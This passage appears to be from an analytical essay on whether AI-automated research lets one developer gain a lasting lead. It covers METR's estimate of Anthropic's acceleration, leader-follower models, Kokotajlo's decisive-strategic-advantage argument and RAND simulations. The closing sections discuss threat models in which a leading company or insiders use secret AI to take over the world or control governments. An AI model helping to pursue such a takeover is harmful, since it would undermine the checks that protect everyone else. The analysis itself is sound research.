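That conclusion suggests a small team is at a disadvantage, but the 80 to 90% figure comes from comparing two models about two years apart, so it doesn't measure what separates the leading company from the second. If two companies train with the same amount of computation, any difference between them must come from something else. By the paper's equation, a company with techniques twice as efficient as those behind GPT-4.5 would have scored about 87% with the same chips, instead of 84.6%. That gain is small, but it could be the whole gap between two well-funded rivals.

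The paper did find large differences in technique between companies. Microsoft, which mostly made small models, got about 60 times as much out of its computation as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. But the evidence on secret techniques is weakest for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies whose lead matters most. The estimates for these companies were too uncertain to show any advantage over small developers in the full sample. OpenAI's central estimate is about 10 times, with a standard error that implies a range from roughly a fifth to more than 500 times.

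Models from the same company also varied widely in efficiency. After adjusting for company and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient in their use of computation as models at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for one job may do badly on a general test. But if a company's techniques reliably gave it an advantage, we would expect its models to differ less.

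Outsiders estimated the amount of computation for most of the large proprietary models, but leaving out those estimates did not change the main result. A bigger problem is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, because the data did not include the computation these models use while answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trends to four measures of progress and checked how well each trend predicted results outside the data used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it. Mertens and colleagues therefore left out an important new technique, and their data end before Anthropic's acceleration began.

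### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on that acceleration comes from METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge for the work.

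METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The current rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

METR combined this with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

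The result depends on which models METR counts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

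The estimated acceleration also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. METR fitted a change of slope, but dprkay also tried a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the ratio to 1.69. All of these versions show some acceleration, but some put it well below a doubling.

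The index may also mislead. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the index's tests that those tests can no longer measure improvement properly, and good scores on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess was that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks that an AI does on its own, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If he is right, Anthropic's index is more informative about AI research but less informative about AI in general.

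Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Midway through the project, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

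*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements are true, but the public one gives the impression of a much smaller speedup.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that describing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, other companies could copy at least part of what made Anthropic faster.

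### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this figure very uncertain. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have advanced at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Researchers said that AI mostly helped them with their work and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though they saw early signs that this might change.

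nostalgebraist suggests a different cause. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 was about the same size, and nobody credited it to AI coding assistants, which were still too weak. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had learned to train reasoning models on a large scale by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. Anthropic may simply have learned to do this a year later. In that case, its acceleration would be a sign of catching up with OpenAI, and not of a feedback loop.

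METR's account leaves some room for this, since METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It mainly argues that AI's contribution had grown by October 2026, but Anthropic removed the reasons. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a major factor, and that a third favoured a cause unrelated to AI that Anthropic had blacked out. The 80% figure may be right, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

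If AI doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. Training computation kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

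Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. The work gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas faster, so she raises her estimate to about ten times as much. She compares this to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside.

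In the earlier formulas, the private multiplier *m* would be 10 and the company's speed *V* would be 2. That implies an in-house share of 11% if inside and outside progress add up, and 56% if every advance needs both. The comparison is loose because Cotra worked backwards from the doubling to get the 10, but it shows that a very large gain in labour can lead to a much smaller gain in the product.

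Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal polls in October, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

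Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code would still make researchers more than twice as productive if the code were as good as before. Under one common economic formula, if coding and other work matter equally and people divide their time between them as before, output rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level (the square root of eight). Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and AI may write longer code than people do for the same job.

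People can also mean very different things by "productive". In April 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a strict test of that claim. The gain passes if the company would be equally happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely. An engineer who produces four times as many programs, including some that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, might honestly report a fourfold gain that fails this test.

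Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude led. Even if people had needed no time for that 26%, and everything else had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The rapid rise is more striking than the level, but the share of tasks Claude led doesn't measure how much it contributed to progress.

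### Faster than its rivals

Anthropic's doubling is relative to its own past pace. If it goes from 15 points a year to 29, it gains 14 points a year on a rival that stays at 15, but nothing on a rival that also reaches 29.

nostalgebraist's comparison suggests that the truth is closer to the second case. OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, and the industry as a whole did not become four times as fast. Anthropic had been moving slightly faster than OpenAI before either of them accelerated, and was again slightly faster afterwards. That small difference helped it overtake, and it is a much smaller advantage than a factor of two.

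METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this, because OpenAI's earlier acceleration had already raised the industry's trend before October 2025. But the estimate does not measure how much Anthropic's rivals sped up, and METR did not examine any other company for this assessment.

The rivals have published different kinds of evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He measured tasks by how long they would take a person, and looked at the length AI could complete 80% of the time. On OpenAI's internal work, this length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than test scores had led forecasters to expect. Naam thinks the tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier.

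Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published anything as detailed as OpenAI's data, so his evidence cannot show that OpenAI was slower. Anthropic's progress might look just as modest on similar tasks, and OpenAI's might look just as fast on AECI. His argument weakens the case for using either company's test scores to measure how quickly its research is speeding up.

OpenAI was using more AI in its research. dprkay reads one of OpenAI's graphs as showing that heavy users roughly doubled their spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August. By then, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day, probably at the prices outside customers pay. This spending doesn't measure how much the research benefited, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic was the only company whose researchers worked with large numbers of AI agents.

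In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and asked other developers to do the same. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If several companies tested their models on the same text, outsiders could directly compare how fast they were improving. But the measure leaves out later training, including the reinforcement learning that probably caused OpenAI's acceleration in 2024.

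### Whether the loop sustains itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch index makes AI research about 9% more productive, short of the 15% that a self-sustaining loop needs. METR's report came out two months later and surprised many people, including some at METR. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

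Cotra's estimate allows a rough check. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers no help at first and made them ten times as productive by the time the company's index had risen 29 points, each point would have raised their productivity by about 8%. That is close to the 9% in the earlier calculation and well below 15%.

The staff polls give a wider range. If the reported gain doubled in four months, the index rose about ten points in that time, and each point added about 7%. If the gain doubled in two months, each point added about 15%, just enough to reach the threshold.

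Both checks treat a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch's. They also count only labour, and if experiments matter as much as Cotra assumes, overall research would gain only about half these percentages. So even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, that would not be enough to overturn the judgment of Cunningham and colleagues.

A feedback loop can speed up progress a great deal even if it is too weak to sustain itself without outside improvements. Dividing their 9% by their 15% gives a feedback gain *k* of roughly 0.6. At that level, each improvement that people make with more chips, staff or ideas eventually leads to a total improvement 2.5 times as large.

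Cotra's argument is the best reason to think the loop is stronger than this. The easy ideas are running out faster than before, but Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so the company needs more and more help from AI just to stay at double its former pace. METR also saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power serious enough to stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed METR's detailed analysis.

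If *k* had risen above 1, Anthropic's progress should have kept getting faster without a matching increase in effort. nostalgebraist sees two roughly straight lines in the company's scores, with a bend in late 2025. dprkay suspects that the rate of progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That pattern would look more like a feedback loop gaining strength, but dprkay adds that it may be noise. Effort was also growing, and dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities was rising by 50 to 100% a year.

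Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition, and she thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But a company can pass a speed threshold without having a self-sustaining feedback loop.

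Because Anthropic also relies on other people's progress, the threshold for its private tools would be higher than 15%. On present evidence, the whole industry would reach a self-sustaining loop well before Anthropic could on its own.

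## Models of a lead when AI does the research

The calculations so far mostly consider only one company's feedback loop. But its rivals copy what they can and use AI in their own research too, so economists and forecasters have modeled two or more developers to see whether the gap between them would grow.

### A leader and a follower

In the model by Gan, the leader's capability is *F* and the follower's is *B*. Leaving out some detail, the follower advances at the speed

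dB/dt = a + d(F − B),

where *a* is the speed of its own research and *d* is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by copying. In the full model *a* rises as the follower gets more computing power and as its AI gets better at research. Gan chose a *d* of 10.6% a month to match the AI Futures Project's lag of six months and catch-up time of twelve.

Some simpler numbers, which are not Gan's, show how the equation works. Suppose the leader advances by 2 units a month, the follower's own research adds 1 unit a month, and *d* is 0.25. When the gap is 10 units, the follower gains 3.5 units a month and starts to catch up. When the gap is 1 unit, it gains only 1.25 and falls further behind. In between, the gap settles at

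(leader's speed − follower's own speed) / d = (2 − 1) / 0.25 = 4 units,

which is two months of the leader's progress. The leader's research stays twice as fast as the follower's, but its lead stops growing because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. If the leader doubled its speed to 4 units a month, the gap would settle at 12 units, or three months. However fast it went, its lead would never reach four months.

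If the leader stopped when it was 4 units ahead, the follower would take about 2.8 months to catch up. That is longer than its two-month lag because it would have less to copy as it got closer. If the leader kept going but slowed to less than 1 unit a month, the follower would eventually overtake it.

In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same date and level of capability. The leader could therefore stay ahead while using less than 1% of its computing power for research, compared with 50% at full speed. In one case, the leader pauses for three years while the follower continues and overtakes it. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and the leader reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after restarting.

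These results depend on the follower being poor at research and good at copying, which Gan inferred from the scenario's guesses about time. In a simplified version of the model with a catch-up time of twelve months, a lag of four months implies that 94% of the follower's progress comes from copying, and a lag of eight months implies 58%. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would take 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that had halted.

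### When progress accelerates

The leader's speed was constant in the simple example, but a feedback loop would make it grow. Suppose instead that the leader's capability and speed both grow exponentially at a rate *g*, and that the follower does no research and only copies. The follower's lag then settles at

ln(1 + g/d) / g

months, and the leader's capability settles at 1 + *g*/*d* times the follower's. If *g* is 0.1, the leader's capability doubles about every seven months, the lag is about 3.4 months, and the leader is 1.4 times as capable. The ratio stays at 1.4, but the gap in units doubles every seven months.

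The table shows what happens at higher growth rates when *d* stays at 0.25.

| Growth rate *g* per month | Time for the leader's capability to double | Follower's lag | Leader's capability compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 1.4 times |
| 0.25 | 2.8 months | 2.8 months | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 months | 2.2 months | 3 times |
| 1 | 0.7 months | 1.6 months | 5 times |

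Faster growth shortens the lag and increases the advantage. A government that saw the lag fall from 3.4 months to 1.6 might conclude that the race was getting closer, even though the leader's capability had risen from 1.4 times the follower's to five times.

At constant speeds, the gap in capability between the leader and the follower stops growing. With steady exponential growth, the gap grows but the ratio of their capabilities does not. The ratio keeps growing only if the growth rate itself keeps rising or if the follower becomes worse at copying. How much these advantages would matter depends on what a unit of capability can do, which the equation does not specify.

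### Hoarded ideas and clock time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world, without a sudden jump in technology. He was answering the objection that a single project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

In his model, each project decides whether to publish its innovations or keep them secret, and it can use its own secrets and everything others publish. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of its 50 rivals has 80. The leader can use 1,100 innovations and each rival 1,080, even though the rivals have 4,000 secrets between them. If more innovations make research faster, the leader pulls further ahead of each rival without ever outpacing all of them together.

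The result depends on the rivals keeping secrets from one another. If they pooled their innovations, each could use up to 5,000. Kokotajlo thought pooling would be hard because AI research relies heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to a single project anyway.

He supported the argument with military history. He believed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI made history move ten times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years might be enough, and at a hundred times as fast, about four months might be. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and thought that leading companies could "go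 quiet" and live on investors' money for about five years. He put the chance of one project gaining a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone works ten times as fast, the same lead in ideas amounts to a tenth as much time.

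He compared the leader and follower to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

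Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to do about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he gave no calculation for the figure. When one reader asked whether an advantage might depend on the number of ideas rather than months, he answered "Maybe." If it does, his correction weakens the original argument much less, because a lead can shrink in time while it grows in ideas. Another reader suggested that leaks depend on social habits that would not speed up with the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough.

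### Bostrom's crossover and the value of secrecy

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a different way for a lead to grow. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to part of the book, quotes his definition of the "crossover", the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. After the crossover, each improvement increases the effort going into the next one. In the terms used earlier, the system then supplies more than half of the progress it uses.

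Bostrom expected a promising project to attract enough interest to reach the crossover. One objection on the guide's page is that projects often attract more interest without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. Another part of the objection is that the argument needs numbers, because it depends on how much effort a project can attract and how much it needs. In his review of the book, Hanson also doubted that a single project would quickly match the world's capacity.

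A system could also pass the crossover without leaving its rivals behind. If five companies' systems passed it within a few months of each other, each system would be the main source of its own improvement, and the winner would depend on what happened in those months. Reaching Bostrom's crossover therefore helps a company most if it gets there well before the others, or if the loop becomes so fast that even a short head start is enough.

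Secrecy could make a head start last longer. A company can use its best model for its own research and sell only weaker or more specialised ones, or limit outsiders' use of the best one. In the first example above, if secrecy reduced *d* from 0.25 to 0.1, the gap would settle at 10 units instead of 4, and the lead would be five months instead of two. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a temporary lead could become a lasting one because AI systems will help make better AI systems. The economists Whitfill and Wu quote his remark in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) as one reason to study the feedback loop.

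But a company that keeps its innovations secret has less to sell, so it earns less. Kokotajlo listed this among the factors that might shorten a lead, because rivals that sell their innovations could use the income to overtake a project that hoards its own. A company with patient investors may be able to forgo that income for a few years, but this becomes harder as the next generation of chips and data centres gets more expensive.

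### What a follower can buy

Followers may be able to buy some of the leader's advantage. Suppose a company's sixth model helps it build a seventh, and the seventh helps it build an eighth. If the company then sells access to the eighth, a rival can use it to build a ninth without paying to develop the seventh or eighth. The feedback loop that was supposed to put the company ahead would then also help its competitor.

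In Gan's equation, renting a leader's model would speed up a follower's own research as well as increase what it can copy. Gan assumes that AI research becomes ten times as fast between the first milestone, AI that automates the engineering of machine learning, and the last, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of a follower's research normally depends on how good its own AI is. If its AI were a quarter of the way between these milestones but it could rent a leader's model from the halfway point, its research would be about 1.8 times as fast as with its own AI.

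The leader can refuse to sell its best model, but rivals can still train their own models on the outputs of the ones it sells. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek did this with its models, and it hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought so competitors can't train on them. Someone might also steal a model's weights. The argument that leads will shrink is strongest if the models on sale are nearly as good at research as the ones developers keep. If a company keeps everything useful for AI research to itself, its rivals can buy its products but can't use them to build better models.

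Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that slightly weaker AI will be in wide use before the most powerful systems arrive. He expects a transition like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times as fast, rather than a jump in economic growth from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. If he is right, the first company to build a very capable AI will face competitors that already use AI almost as good. Its lead over researchers with no AI would then be a poor guide to its lead over those competitors.

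Christiano's argument depends on useful but weaker systems appearing early enough for others to adopt them. It does not rule out one country gaining a large lead over others. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress accelerates. He had doubts about smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that a company might not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and other means.

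The engineer Eric Drexler pictures automated research as a large collection of specialised AI services. One might suggest experiments, another write the code, and a third check the results. People could combine these services to develop better ones, so no single AI would need to improve itself. This resembles the computer industry, where separate companies improved chips, disk drives and software.

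Drexler's account makes a global loop easier to imagine, but it leaves open who would own the services. If many companies sold them, a small developer could use the same research tools as a large one. If one company owned the best services and used them only internally, thousands of specialised programs could form a local loop just as well as a single AI could.

### Chips and automated researchers

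All these arguments assume that the loop keeps going. In September 2026 a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic examined whether automated research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), focuses on software, which developers can improve without waiting for new chip factories.

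The number of chips determines the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than current systems. Even then, 20 million researchers would not make progress 20 million times as fast.

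The estimated acceleration depends on *r*, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. As in the growth model described earlier, automated research speeds up only if *r* is above 1. Earlier work on three areas of AI research gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With average figures from that work, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

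Such acceleration would turn a short lag into a large gap in software quality. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. If a rival started four months behind and then followed exactly the same path as the leader, the leader's software would at first be about 1.9 times as good as the rival's. After the leader's nine doublings, it would be about 23 times as good, although the rival would still be four months behind. Copying would reduce this advantage, as would anything that stopped progress from accelerating.

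For two of the three areas, the 90% intervals for *r* include values below 1, which would give the opposite result. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues list four things that could hold the loop back: ideas getting harder to find, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI cannot do, and slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more.

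Whitfill and Wu studied the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

Suppose labour and computing power start equally important, and AI gives a company 100 times as much labour but no more chips for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, the company's effective research effort grows about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it grows tenfold, as in Cotra's calculation. With 0.5, it only about doubles, and with zero, it does not grow.

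Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing power the companies used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would allow a software-only explosion if ideas did not get harder to find too quickly.

The second calculation assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models to remain useful, so each experiment becomes more expensive over time even if chips become cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

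The two estimates therefore mostly reflect different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data cannot settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing. They assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that an error here could badly distort the second estimate.

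Either way, their equations give an advantage to companies with more chips. If labour can replace experiments, most of the labour will come from AI that runs on chips. A small team could still compete by making its AI more efficient, since AI that needs half as much computing power can supply the same number of researchers with half the chips. If labour cannot replace large experiments, competing through efficiency is much harder. A better algorithm reduces the computing power needed for an experiment, but it reduces the computing power needed for the largest model in the same proportion, so the company can run no more experiments at the scale of that model than before.

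However, several companies and governments can afford huge numbers of chips. A computing bottleneck is therefore a better explanation for why a small newcomer would struggle than for why one large developer would leave the others behind. To pull ahead, a large developer would need to own far more chips than its closest rival or stop that rival from buying them. A bottleneck would also slow the leader's own feedback loop, giving rivals more time to build data centres.

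### RAND's conditions for a lasting lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma of the American research organisation RAND models two competing groups of countries to examine when a temporary lead in artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the work people can, would become self-reinforcing. The model includes chips and income, and follows the gaps between the leader and the follower in how good their technology is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have.

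A lead can grow in this model if better technology speeds up its own improvement by more than copying slows the leader's advance away from the follower. It can also grow without such a loop. Wider use of AI provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful, a lead that would otherwise fade grows if

βρ > λₓλ_z.

Here β is the strength of the link from use to quality, ρ is the strength of the link from quality to use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change on their own, which are negative if the gaps would close. If both links are 0.9 and both gaps would close on their own at 0.2 a year, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. If the links are 0.05 and 0.1 and both gaps would close on their own at 0.25 a year, the left side is 0.005 and the right side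 is 0.0625, so the lead fades.

A shortage of hardware can slow the leader, but it can also help a leader that is richer than its rivals. That leader can buy more chips, use more AI, learn more from using it, and become richer still. The lead grows if this loop is strong enough to outweigh copying and the follower's own investment.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each, varying these and other quantities. In about 21%, the two sides moved back towards equality, and in about half, the leader's income ended up at least 100 times the follower's. The gap in technology was self-reinforcing in 96% of those 100-fold cases. The length of the initial head start barely changed how often the two sides converged, but it affected how far apart they ended up. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of simulations that ended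 with a gap of at least 100-fold from 46% to 62%.

These percentages reflect the simulations' assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the feedback in technology evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed a self-reinforcing gap from the start. The upper end of the range also assumes that a quarter of the leader's gain from automated software research would survive copying and other spillovers, which is close to assuming an answer to whether the loop stays local. If most improvements spread quickly, a smaller share would be more realistic and fewer leads would grow.

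The extreme gaps also depend on catch-up forces that do not strengthen as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did strengthen, the lead could become very large but finite instead of growing without limit. The two sides in the model are also whole economies, while a company has to buy many things that a group of countries can make for itself.

The cause of a lead affects what a follower can do about it. In further simulations, the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich, with measures that slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the strongest package of measures prevented it in 93% without self-reinforcing technology, but in only about 12% with it.

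### Concentration of power

Chan and colleagues worry about what a lead would let its holder do. They argue that checks within and between governments and companies work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A country might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, where AI can act without waiting for new weapons to be built. Its rivals might attack, or threaten to, before that happened.

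People inside a leading company or government could also use secret AI systems against the institutions meant to control them, for example by persuading important officials. Later, if AI did the work of soldiers and civil servants, someone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

The calculation of *r* does not show that any of this would happen, because it covers only one developer's software and no competitors. The case for concentration also requires the leader's advantage to be useful before others catch up. Chan and colleagues mention that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that progress outside computing might still wait for experiments and supply chains. AI might also help defenders more than attackers in some fields.

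Governments could create a lead. Chan and colleagues want them to prepare ways to slow automated AI research if it becomes dangerous, but warn that badly written rules could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. That company would then pull ahead without improving its research.
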